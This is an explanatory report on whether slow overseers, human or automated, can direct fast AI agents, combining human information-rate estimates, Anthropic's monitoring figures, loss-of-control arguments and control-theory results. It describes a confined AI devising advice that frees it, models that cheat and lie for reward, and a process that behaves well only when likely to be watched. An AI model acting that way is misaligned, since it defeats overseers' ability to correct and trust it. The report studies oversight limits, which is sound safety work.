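# Bandwidth limits on oversight: can a slow controller direct faster processes?

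## What does it mean for an overseer to have limited bandwidth?

A bandwidth limit on oversight is a limit on how much a supervisor can take in, decide and send back in a given time, relative to the speed of whatever it supervises. The supervisor may be a person, a committee or a computer program. Air traffic controllers, plant operators and company boards all work under such limits, and engineers studied them long before anyone applied the idea to artificial intelligence. The limits matter for AI now because companies use language models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and run too many for staff to watch each one. Some writers conclude that a slow supervisor cannot fully control a faster system. Others answer that a supervisor with limited bandwidth can still direct much of what the system does by delegating well, working from good summaries and checking results.

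An *overseer* is a higher-level controller, human or automated, whose job is to direct a faster, lower-level system, called the *process*. "Bandwidth" is a loose word for the overseer's limits, and it covers three quantities that engineers distinguish.

### Three limits in one loop

An overseer directs a process through a feedback loop. It observes the process, decides what to do, acts, and observes again to see what the action achieved. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. Its requirements for control include a working feedback loop and "requisite variety", roughly a wide enough range of responses to the problems that can arise. Any step of the loop can fail. Observations may be too coarse or out of date, a decision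 may stall, and an action may come at the wrong moment. An overseer that observes accurately and decides sensibly can still fail because it acts too late.

*Throughput* is how much information an overseer can take in or send out, measured in bits per second. (One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.) *Latency* is the time between an event in the process and the overseer's response taking effect. *Loop rate* is the number of cycles of observing, deciding and acting that a controller completes per second.

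Suppose a director runs a warehouse in another city by post. She reads quickly, but a letter takes half a day in each direction, so her answer takes effect a day after the event that prompted it. If she learns to read twice as fast, her throughput doubles but the delay is still a day. A telephone would cut the latency to seconds without increasing the number of words she can take in per minute. Her loop rate, which is how often she reviews the warehouse and responds, is separate from both. If she sent a letter every hour, she would complete twenty-four cycles a day, each a day late. If she attended to the warehouse only on Mondays, she would complete one cycle a week, however fast she read or the post travelled.

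The limits are linked in one way, since a low loop rate sets a minimum for the worst-case latency. A problem that arises on Monday evening waits a week before the director looks again. But a high loop rate doesn't guarantee low latency, as the hourly letters show. Distinguishing the limits also matters in practice, because a remedy for one can make another worse. If the director hires ten assistants to read the reports, she raises her throughput, but if all eleven of them have to meet before anyone replies, she also raises her latency.

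### The channel up and the channel down

An overseer has two channels to the process. One carries observations up, such as logs, test results, dashboards, and summaries, and the other carries instructions down, such as orders, rules, approvals, and commands to stop. Each has its own throughput and delay. The delays add up, because an observation has to reach the overseer, who then has to think and send a response before anything changes. Extra throughput in one channel cannot make up for a shortage in the other.

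The channel that carries information up to an overseer and the one that carries her decisions down often have very different widths. Choosing one of N equally likely options sends log₂ N bits, so a manager who picks one of 1,024 prepared plans sends ten bits. A reviewer who can only approve or reject sends at most one bit, even if she read four hundred pages first. If she concludes that the work is sound except for one paragraph, she has no way to say which one. A head office that can issue orders of any length but sees only a monthly total has the opposite problem, because it will have to guess at most of the detail in its orders.

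### Control, oversight and when the overseer acts

How much a delay hurts depends on when the overseer has to act. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found the words "control" and "oversight" conflated or used interchangeably in much of the literature on management and AI, and proposed a distinction based partly on timing. *Control* is operational. People exercise it before or while a system runs, through technical or managerial means, to prevent failures. *Oversight* either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or change incentives so that fewer occur. They use "supervision" for both together.

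Manheim and Homewood's example of pure control is an automated fuel injector pump, which works too quickly for any human to oversee, so engineers formalise the situations it can meet and enforce limits in advance. Examples of oversight include audits of past logs, reports of near misses, and a right to appeal an automated decision to a human. The two categories overlap in practice. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection as oversight because a person responds to alerts rather than watching continuously, but that person then has to stop or change something, which is control. They acknowledge that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control to do so. A quality inspector at the end of a production line can also count as either an outside overseer or part of a larger system with a human in its loop. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management and add that it can affect how the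 firm runs the line.

The scheme is useful here because each kind of supervision faces a different limit. Constraints that engineers set beforehand work without waiting for the overseer, since they are already in place when the process starts, but they only cover cases that somebody anticipated. Latency matters most for real-time control because the overseer must respond before the action takes effect, and Manheim and Homewood consider such control often infeasible. Review after the event can tolerate a late response wherever people can undo the damage, but it still needs enough throughput to get through the record. A reviewer who falls further behind each week will eventually find problems too late to correct them.

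Most people, and most regulations, use "oversight" for all of this. This report uses the word in the same broad sense, equivalent to Manheim and Homewood's "supervision", and specifies whether the oversight happens beforehand, in real time or afterwards where the distinction matters.

### Ten bits per second

When the overseer is a person, the best-known estimate of the channel's capacity is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister (2024) reached this figure for human behaviour in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, using measurements from most of a century.

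Typing shows how they get there. An expert typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. It would be a mistake to count the keys on the keyboard and treat each stroke as a free choice among them, because English is highly predictable: a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can usually guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries only about one bit that the reader could not have guessed. Hence:

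2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on this predictability. When they have to copy random characters, their speed drops sharply.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that slow fingers don't explain the low human information rate. In this event, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder studied it for roughly 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 bits at just under 12 bits per second before he began solving it. Other rates in their survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to nearly 18 for memorising a shuffled deck of cards, with expert Tetris at 7 and professional StarCraft at 10. The idea of a steady human rate is much older than their paper. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the psychologist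 Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time in a simple choice task grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies a constant number of bits per second.

Zheng and Meister compare this low rate with the rate at which the senses take in information. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The ratio of sensory input to behaviour is about a hundred million to one.

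Both figures in that ratio can be disputed. The sensory figure depends heavily on where one measures. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's intrinsic activity, gives 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and only 10⁴ reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. Using the last figure as the input reduces the ratio from a hundred million to about a thousand. Xie and Alanwar (2026) collected such rival estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and judged them accurate to about an order of magnitude.

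The behavioural figure depends on what counts as behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) states the definition well: the rate is the uncertainty that a person removes per second about the outcome of the task. Hitting a different key changes the text and counts. Hitting the same key harder, or blinking between strokes, does not count, though sensors on the typist's muscles would record plenty of both. So the famous ratio sets the full capacity of the eye against the small part of human output that a task rewards, and these are different kinds of quantity. (How a few bits of decision unfold into the coordinated movement of ten fingers is a question about motor control.)

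Zheng and Meister also try to answer the objection that a great deal of information may enter the brain without our noticing. They consider an experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. They calculate that even if the brain had learned the new range of angles perfectly, it would have acquired only two bits. This is a good reply about slow learning, but a weaker one about the unconscious use of information from moment to moment, such as the corrections that keep a typist upright in her chair.

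Estimates of how much information speech conveys depend heavily on the method. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that all of them convey about 39 bits per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the calculation multiplies the information in a syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 bits across the languages, by the number of syllables spoken per second. Speakers of languages with denser syllables produce fewer of them per second. Zheng and Meister, however, estimate that a listener to an English lecture at 160 words a minute takes in only 13 bits per second. Most of the threefold gap probably arises because their figure of one bit per character assumes a listener who predicts well from a long stretch of context, while the syllable calculation is based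 on less prediction. Their estimate of "about 10" is the middle of a range that spans a factor of ten, and their table includes the 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

*Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Shannon himself was uneasy about loose applications of his theory, which deals with whole sets of possible messages, while a mind deals with the particular message in front of it. This matters for an overseer because bits measure how surprising a message is, not how important it is. A message of only a few bits, such as "Stop the pump", can matter a great deal.

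The estimate is still useful despite those reservations. At 10 bits per second, a person working at full speed for eight hours would send 288,000 bits of decisions, or 36 kilobytes. Many of the measurements behind the estimate come from experts and record holders, so an ordinary working day will produce less. If a critic preferred 50 bits per second, the total would be 180 kilobytes, which would not change the comparison with machines much.

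### One reader and 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on the agents that do research and engineering inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. How much of their text could one person read?

The answer needs an assumption about output. Let each agent write 100 words a minute, averaged over the whole day. That is a little slower than Zheng and Meister's typist and far slower than a language model can generate text, which leaves room for the time an agent spends waiting for programs to run. For the reader, Xie and Alanwar cite a speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. The rest is arithmetic, and only as good as the assumed 100 words:

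| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Text from 30,000 agents | 3 million words a minute |
| People needed to read it as it appears, without a break | about 12,600 |
| Text from the agents in 24 hours | 4.32 billion words |
| One person's reading in an eight-hour day | about 114,000 words |
| Working days for that person to read one day's text | about 37,800 |

At 250 working days a year, the last line comes to roughly 150 years of reading for each day of output. If the assumption is ten times too high, a day's output would still take fifteen years to read. One reader could keep up only if each agent wrote fewer than four words a day.

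If anything, these numbers overstate how much a person can check, because a fair share of what such agents write is code, and checking code is slower than reading prose. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, says that human code review has already become the bottleneck at the company.

A second comparison needs no assumption about words. Mint reports more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 370 a second. An automated monitor checks every action before it goes ahead, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human each week. These are all Anthropic's own figures, though Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let independent evaluators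 verify its safety practices.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) names coverage, latency and escalation rate as the three variables Anthropic uses to judge this arrangement. Coverage is complete in the sense that a program processes every action, but people see only fifty cases. One full-time reviewer on a forty-hour week could spend 48 minutes on each case, enough to read more than 11,000 words, so human throughput is not an obstacle at that last step. However, the reviewer's view of the other transcripts depends on the programs that chose the fifty.

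## Why might a slow overseer lose control of a fast system?

An overseer who sees fifty cases a week, out of more than two hundred million decisions, may still be in charge if her rules are good and the programs that pick her cases pick well. But several writers think a wide enough gap in speed would leave her in charge in name only, and some think this would happen even with a system that wants to obey her. Their stories are about subjects as different as prisoners, chief executives and potted plants, but most rely on similar reasoning.

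### Five premises and a conclusion

In its strongest form, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. *Coverage.* The process takes more actions that matter to the overseer than she has the throughput to inspect.
2. *Reaction.* Some of those actions do damage that nobody can undo, and do it before her response can take effect.
3. *Specification.* She can't make up for this with instructions, because the process keeps meeting situations that her instructions don't settle, and she can't write new ones as fast as the situations arise.
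4. Something other than the overseer decides whatever she has neither settled beforehand nor corrected in time.
5. Nobody will slow the process to her speed, because its speed is a large part of what makes it worth running.

Therefore, the process will sometimes take important actions that the overseer did not choose and cannot reverse. She does not fully control it, and her share of the decisions shrinks as it gets faster.

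The fourth premise is close to a truism and the fifth is a guess about economics. Most of the dispute is about coverage, reaction and specification. An overseer can control an action by laying down a rule that covers it, or by seeing it and responding before the damage is permanent. The argument needs both methods to fail for the same action, which is easy to miss. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a day, of which only thirty (payments to new suppliers, say) are irreversible. The overseer can't inspect a million actions, but if the software holds those thirty until she approves them, she may lose very little by never seeing the rest. A defender of the argument has to show that the irreversible actions are too numerous to inspect or too hard to recognise in advance.

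The argument also depends heavily on the word "fully". No head of a large firm has ever chosen every action the firm takes, so the conclusion as worded is true of all of them, and few people find that alarming. The conclusion is frightening only if the actions the overseer didn't choose include very bad ones, and each version of the argument has its own reason to expect this.

### A prisoner with slow masters

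In March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a paper at a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that considered whether people could keep a superhuman machine safe by confining it. In his thought experiment, which the website Museum of Synthetic Voices retells, you are locked in a house with limited access to the outside world, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of your own time you would think up advice that sounded helpful to your masters and also happened to set you free.

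At that ratio, one second for the masters is eleven and a half days for the prisoner. If they spend a minute reading a proposal, the prisoner has nearly two years to prepare for their possible answers. Their eight-hour working day gives it more than nine hundred years.

The masters control the door completely, but they can't inspect the thinking behind the prisoner's advice. The narrow channel therefore protects them only as long as they refuse to act on that advice, and if they refuse, the prisoner is of no use to them.

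Vinge's argument depends on the prisoner wanting to escape, since nine hundred years of thinking time wouldn't make a contented prisoner dangerous. The most prominent recent argument of this kind also depends on hostile aims. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, foresees billions of AI agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects hostile aims because current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He lists speed as one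 of several advantages, along with hacking, persuasion and new weapons. This is evidence about motive, and we can't learn much from it about whether a slow overseer could direct an honest system.

Thinking faster may also achieve less than Vinge's figures suggest. Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, asks what a person could do with a room, borrowed from an anime series, in which far more time passes inside than outside. He finds surprisingly few uses and none that would change the world. Part of the trouble is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a job leaves the time for the other parts unchanged. Suppose that nine-tenths of a project is thinking and one-tenth is waiting for experiments, deliveries and replies. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

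1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000) ≈ 9.9

Gwern thinks an emulated brain would escape or reduce most of the room's drawbacks, which come from shutting a human body up alone, and could exploit its speed quite effectively, so he doesn't take this as a reason to relax about AI. Still, an overseer needs to keep up with the rate at which the process changes things she cares about, and in a laboratory or a factory the waiting often sets that rate. Writing code or moving money involves much less waiting, so there she faces something closer to the full speed ratio.

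### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. His *Control Inversion* (2025) compares people who try to control a superintelligent AI to a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her rapidly expanding company. This analogy involves no prison and no hostile motive. Clark describes what follows in *Import AI 435*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Several working weeks pass at the company while she sleeps. Her staff mean well, but they can't wait for her to wake, so they find bureaucratic ways around her and try to transfer as many decisions as possible to themselves. She ends up with very little to decide, although nobody rebels.

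Each eight-hour shift at the company lasts 9.6 minutes for her. At the human rates from the previous section, that is roughly enough time to read 2,300 words of non-fiction at the usual speed, or to type about 1,150 words if she types like an expert. A decision that needs ten minutes of her thought reaches the staff just over a shift after they ask for it, and a night's sleep delays her answer by fifty shifts.

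The 1,150 words are not a severe limit, since a daily memo of that length would be a lot from most chief executives. A chief executive at normal speed with fifty times as many staff would also have just as much to read. The problem specific to her slowness is delay. A negotiation with ten rounds, each needing ten minutes of her thought, holds up the company for more than ten shifts, so a conscientious manager would understandably start to settle such things without her.

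Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, found the analogy "quite persuasive". He wrote that arguments like Aguirre's are getting harder to rebut because problems that people had warned of for years, such as misaligned goals and systems that game their reward, now turn up in deployed AI. But in those cases the systems do something other than what their developers want, whereas the staff in the story want what the executive wants. Clark's examples therefore support the part of Aguirre's case that deals with hostile systems. The analogy of the slow executive is plausible for office workers but has not been tested for AI agents.

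Owners might also give up control voluntarily. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do nearly everything, and do it better than rivals that still combine people with AI. If people only slow such a business down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to step back from running it, and competition could spread the practice through the whole economy. Ball says he often encounters this outlook in the technology industry and would not call it positive. His scenario is the best support for the fifth premise, but it assumes that people do nothing except slow the business down. If their review also prevents expensive mistakes, a company that drops it pays for those mistakes.

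The newsletter Understanding AI takes a calmer view. It predicts that machines will make more and more tactical decisions on their own, as Waymo's driverless cars already do from second to second, but that generals will probably still choose where on the battlefield to fight and what kinds of target to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a ceiling on machine intelligence, and asked why people would stay better at strategy. But people can reserve strategic decisions for themselves even if machines would decide better. Whether a slow overseer can keep up depends on how often strategy has to change. If the slow executive's company needs a new strategy every quarter, she has to produce one every 44 hours, which is hard but possible. At Vinge's ratio, she would have to produce one every eight seconds.

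### Would a loyal system stay under control?

Aguirre goes further than the story of the executive requires, claiming that even with perfect alignment, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make human control of a superintelligence impossible or meaningless. By control he means that people can understand what the system is doing, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Alignment concerns which goals the system has. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he illustrated the difference with parents, who want what is good for their children but are not under their children's control, and with employees, who may disagree with a chief executive about everything and still do as she says.

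The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked why intelligence and obedience should conflict, since a genie is enormously powerful and yet obeys whoever owns the lamp. Aguirre answered by imagining a version of himself who runs a thousand times faster than Greenberg and sincerely wants to be a good employee. Greenberg tells him to invent a fusion reactor, and he needs to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If Greenberg takes ten seconds to answer, the fast Aguirre waits nearly three hours. Aguirre said he would probably just decide for himself, and would go on to make many other decisions the same way, because the waiting would otherwise cripple him.

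It is unclear whether a slow overseer would lose control of a fast system. Suppose a project would take a person 1,000 hours and takes the fast worker one hour. The worker stops whenever it has a question and waits for the overseer's answer.

| Questions | Overseer's time for each | Total time | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 hour | 1,000 times |
| 60 | 1 minute | 2 hours | 500 times |
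| 60 | 1 hour | 61 hours | 16 times |
| 6,000 | 1 minute | 101 hours | 10 times |

Sixty quick consultations halve the worker's speed, which still leaves it five hundred times faster than a person. Aguirre said in the same interview that a system that has to keep coming back for feedback runs at the overseer's speed, but this is true only if it asks about nearly everything or if she takes a very long time to answer each question. A three-hour wait would be tedious for a human employee but need not be a problem for software, which could also work on other parts of the project in the meantime.

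So a loyal process can remain under a good deal of control if it knows which sixty questions to ask, but it may well not know. Greenberg gave the example of a language model with access to his email and bank account. Before going to bed, he tells it to make him some money, and by morning it may have done 20,000 things. Checking them at ten seconds each would take him more than 55 hours. Aguirre thought it almost certain that Greenberg wouldn't approve of some of them. The model needn't be disloyal for this to happen, because "make me money" leaves out the law, ethics and everything else Greenberg cares about. A model that meant well but didn't know what he would object to would have no reason to stop and ask.

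"Perfect alignment" could therefore mean two things. If it means only goodwill, Aguirre is right that the problem remains, because goodwill doesn't give the process the information the overseer left out. If it also means that the process knows all her preferences, including her views on cases she has never considered, then it doesn't need to ask, and she gets what she wants without steering. She would still lack some of the five powers. For example, if the process works at a thousand times human speed, an order to stop that arrives a minute late comes after the equivalent of nearly seventeen hours of human work. Whether she should mind depends on whether she values control for its own sake or for its results.

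Aguirre also imagines an AI devoted to a potted fern, which has left it detailed notes and can answer one question a week. The fern is clearly not in control, because it has no opinions to consult and couldn't recognise a bad plan however long it studied one. Where the obstacle is a lack of understanding, as it is here, an overseer who read and replied a thousand times faster would be no better off.

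Bandwidth matters again when the overseer can't assume that the process is loyal, as the discussion of perfect alignment does. In practice she has to infer loyalty from the small part of the record she reads, and a process that behaved well only when someone was likely to look could produce the same fifty cases as one that always behaved well.

### Effects that outrun correction

Two other versions don't involve a human overseer facing one fast machine. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, includes "loss of control through speed" in its list of arguments that AI threatens humanity's future. On this argument, progress in AI might cause very rapid change in technology and society. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so events could move too fast for human choices to have much effect. A future that people have no part in choosing is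 likely to be bad by their standards. The slow overseer here is society as a whole, which may be unable to react in time even if every machine obeys.

The last step is the most doubtful, since people could choose institutions and rules before the rapid change begins, and those might still work well enough afterwards. They could also try to limit the pace. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI monitoring to help people stay in control, and to keep well-aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. As Zvi reads it, even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

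Remmelt Ellen, who researches theoretical limits to the control of AI, argues more broadly in *The Control Problem* that no method of control can safely contain the worldwide feedback effects of "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning AI that can maintain itself without people. To keep its effects on the world within safe bounds, such machinery would have to detect them, model what they lead to and correct the harmful ones. But the machinery has finite hardware for processing signals, and it interacts with the world in more ways than it can measure, let alone model. Ellen calls this a "fundamental inequality" and concludes that some effects will always escape correction. Ellen also expects the escaped effects to add up in one direction, because those that happen to help the machinery persist and spread will lead to more such effects.

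Replacing the slow human with a machine, even a perfectly loyal one of any speed, doesn't help, because the machine has more effects on the world as well as more capacity to correct them. The post *Requisite Variety* makes a related argument from Ashby's law, a result about how many different responses a controller needs. It concludes that humans must greatly increase their cognitive throughput or surrender control to increasingly complex AI systems. Its author labels the step from the law to AI as speculative.

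Ellen's inequality is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. Every controller leaves nearly all of its effects unmodelled. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking any of the air molecules. The argument also needs some uncorrected effect to both matter and grow, and whether one does depends on the particular minds and world in question, as critics have objected. In the discussion under *The Control Problem*, one commenter doubted that machines must displace living things, since machines could leave Earth or settle into a symbiosis like those evolution has produced before. Another objection is that a single aligned AI might avoid the dynamic. Ellen replied that such objections rely on an AI having the very ability that the inequality rules out. That reply works against someone who expects an AI to correct everything, but is weaker against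 someone who expects it to correct enough. To answer the latter, Ellen would have to say how much harm must get through and how quickly it would build up.

Similar doubts apply to other claims of impossibility. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) gathers arguments from several fields that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but this again leaves open how much control would remain. A reader of a similar post, *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, accepted that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems but complained that the post covered two extreme cases and dismissed everything between them. Overseers do nearly all their work between those extremes, deciding some actions, catching others and letting the rest go.

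In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wrote that superintelligence is something "we absolutely will not control". He is more guarded in *Control Inversion*, where he allows that a technical path might exist in theory, through formally verified systems (programs mathematically proven to meet a written specification) that developers build with extreme care and make more capable only gradually. He adds that this would require an almost complete reversal of the industry's priorities, so his argument becomes one about what companies are likely to do rather than what is possible. The concession affects the three claims unequally. A proof covers every run of the program, including unwatched ones, and is finished before the program starts, so it could help greatly with coverage and reaction for whatever properties developers manage to prove. It doesn't help with specification,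 because a program can meet its written specification perfectly and still do something that the specification's writers forgot to forbid.

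## How much information does a controller need, according to the theorems?

Mathematicians and engineers have worked out how much information an overseer needs to direct a process, at least for simple systems. Several of the arguments for loss of control instead assume that she must match the process decision for decision or effect for effect. The oldest result is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), set out in 1956. Later results deal with processes that keep running while the overseer thinks, and one of them gives the minimum information she needs in bits per second.

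### Ashby's law in a small table

A caretaker looks after a room that would stay at 20 degrees if it lost no heat. Depending on the weather, it loses a whole number of degrees from 0 to 5. Her heater has three settings, which add 0, 2 or 4 degrees, and she sees the weather before she picks one. The table gives the temperature for every combination, with her best choices in bold.

| Heat lost | Heater off | Low (+2) | High (+4) |
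|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **20** | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | **19** | 21 | 23 |
| 2 | 18 | **20** | 22 |
| 3 | 17 | **19** | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | **20** |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | **19** |

The six kinds of weather produce six temperatures if she never touches the heater, but only two if she follows the bold entries. She can't get down to one with this heater because no temperature appears twice in the same column. Each of the three settings gives 20 degrees in only one kind of weather, so at least three of the six kinds must produce a different temperature. By the same reasoning, a regulator with r responses to d disturbances can't cut the number of outcomes below d/r, which here is 6/3 = 2.

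Ashby used *variety* for both the number of distinguishable possibilities and that number's base-2 logarithm. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the caretaker's outcomes have a variety of at least log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit.

Counting treats a once-in-a-century blizzard like ordinary rain. Entropy, Shannon's measure of average uncertainty, also takes account of how often each thing happens. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome. H(D) is the entropy of the disturbance, and H(D|R) is what remains of it for someone who knows the response. Then

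H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The outer steps hold for any quantities. On average, knowing the response can't make the outcome less certain, and it can't remove more than H(R) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance. The middle step assumes that no column of the table repeats an entry, so that for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Satisfying the law is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. The law also limits only the number of possible outcomes, regardless of how bad they are. A weaker heater that added 0, 1 or 2 degrees could also hold the room to two temperatures, but they would be 20 and 17 degrees.

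### What the law does not require

Ashby's law limits how steadily a regulator can hold a chosen outcome. The regulator doesn't have to match every state of the thing it regulates, and a different goal can completely change what the law requires. Suppose the caretaker only needs the room to be at 18 degrees or above. She can set the heater to high and leave it there, because every entry in that column is warm enough. Her response has no variety, yet the outcome she cares about never changes. This doesn't contradict the law, because the assumption behind its middle step no longer holds when six disturbances lead to the same outcome, "warm enough".

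Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes control as stopping variety from passing from the environment into the system, whereas a telephone line is meant to pass variety on. Insulation blocks variety without the controller having to make any decisions. If thicker walls cut the number of possible losses from six to three, the caretaker has much less to correct with the three settings. A common extension of the inequality subtracts a term for this kind of buffering.

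Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a limited tautology rather than a general truth about the world, and warned that designers who treat it as a general truth may miss options. This criticism seems right about how people use the law. The inequality is a theorem, but someone has to decide which outcomes count as different, and how much information the controller needs depends heavily on that decision.

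The law also does not include time. The caretaker sees the weather and responds at once. We can include time by counting sequences of choices instead of single ones. If the weather changes independently every hour and all six kinds are equally likely, a day brings 24 × 2.58, or about 62, bits of disturbance. A caretaker who visits once a day supplies fewer than two bits of response, so at least 60 bits of variation remain in the day's temperatures. If each kind of weather lasts all day, however, the disturbance is only 2.58 bits, and one morning visit works as well as constant attendance.

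In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991, first published in 1958), Ashby concluded that one person can process only so much information and so can regulate only so much. He did not treat this as a limit on oversight in general, because he thought a team of n people might have a limit n times as high if someone organised it efficiently. He considered the understanding of organisation at the time pitifully small.

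### A model that can leave things out

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that is usually summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but what they proved is much weaker. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, because choosing at random between two equally good responses gains nothing. Its behaviour is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby counted such a function as a model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that overseeing a large AI system requires a faithful model of it, which nobody has.

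The function can discard information. The caretaker's rule maps losses of 0 and 1 to "off", 2 and 3 to "low", and 4 and 5 to "high", so it doesn't need to distinguish a loss of 4 from a loss of 5. A card listing these three settings and their losses would be a model in this sense, although it couldn't predict the weather or explain why rooms get cold. Some critics doubt that the proof supports even the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, and the theorem doesn't show how a regulator could acquire the right model.

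### What watching is worth

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd put a number on the value of observation in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They compared a controller that acts on what it observes with one that acts blindly, and measured success by how far each reduces the entropy of the system's state. Their bound is

reduction with feedback ≤ best blind reduction + I(X;C)

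where I(X;C), the mutual information, is the number of bits the controller has learned about the state X. Feedback can beat blind control only by what the controller has learned.

For example, an overseer wants a switch to be off. The switch is equally likely to be on or off, and she can only flip it or leave it alone. If she acts blindly, either choice leaves it equally likely to be on or off, so the blind term is zero. With a reliable indicator light, she learns one bit and removes all the uncertainty. If the light is wrong 11% of the time, she learns half a bit. The switch then ends up on 11% of the time, which leaves the other half bit of uncertainty.

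The blind term is often large, and discussions of oversight tend to neglect it. An operator can restore a computer to a known state from a saved copy without finding out what went wrong. An overseer with such a reset can remove a lot of uncertainty with very little knowledge, but she still has to decide when to use it, and it erases the work done since the last copy.

### One bit per doubling

A caretaker who gets one afternoon wrong can start afresh the next day, but in many processes an uncorrected error keeps growing, like the lean of a broom balanced on a palm. Engineers call such processes *unstable*, and the *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum rate of information needed to keep one under control.

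Suppose the process drifts from its target by an amount x, and the drift doubles at every step. A fresh disturbance of at most B also arrives at each step, and the overseer subtracts a correction u:

next x = 2x + disturbance − u

A sensor sees x exactly but can send the overseer only one of M messages per step. If she already knows that x lies within C of some value, the sensor can divide that range into M equal parts and tell her which part x is in. She aims her correction at the middle of that part. She may be wrong by as much as C/M, that error doubles, and the new disturbance comes on top, so her next range is

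C′ = (2/M) C + B

| Messages (M) | Bits per step | Worst error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | more than doubles every step |
| 2 | 1 | grows by B every step |
| 3 | 1.58 | settles at 3B |
| 4 | 2 | settles at 2B |
| 1,024 | 10 | settles at just over B |

One bit per step exactly offsets the doubling but leaves no capacity for new disturbances, so the overseer needs more than one. If she must choose every message from the same fixed list, the list needs at least three messages. If message length can vary between steps, she can bring the average as close to one bit as she likes. Extra capacity soon stops helping. Ten bits per step give about half the error of two bits, and no number of bits brings the error below B, because each disturbance arrives too late for that step's message to account for it.

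If errors grow by a factor of a per step instead of 2, the threshold is log₂ a bits per step. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) traces this result to early studies of the worst case, which showed that an unstable system with a single variable can be kept within bounds if and only if the data rate exceeds that threshold. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, settled the harder case in which disturbances have no upper limit. There too, the minimum number of possible messages per step is the smallest whole number above a, so one yes-or-no answer per step is enough when errors grow by less than a factor of two.

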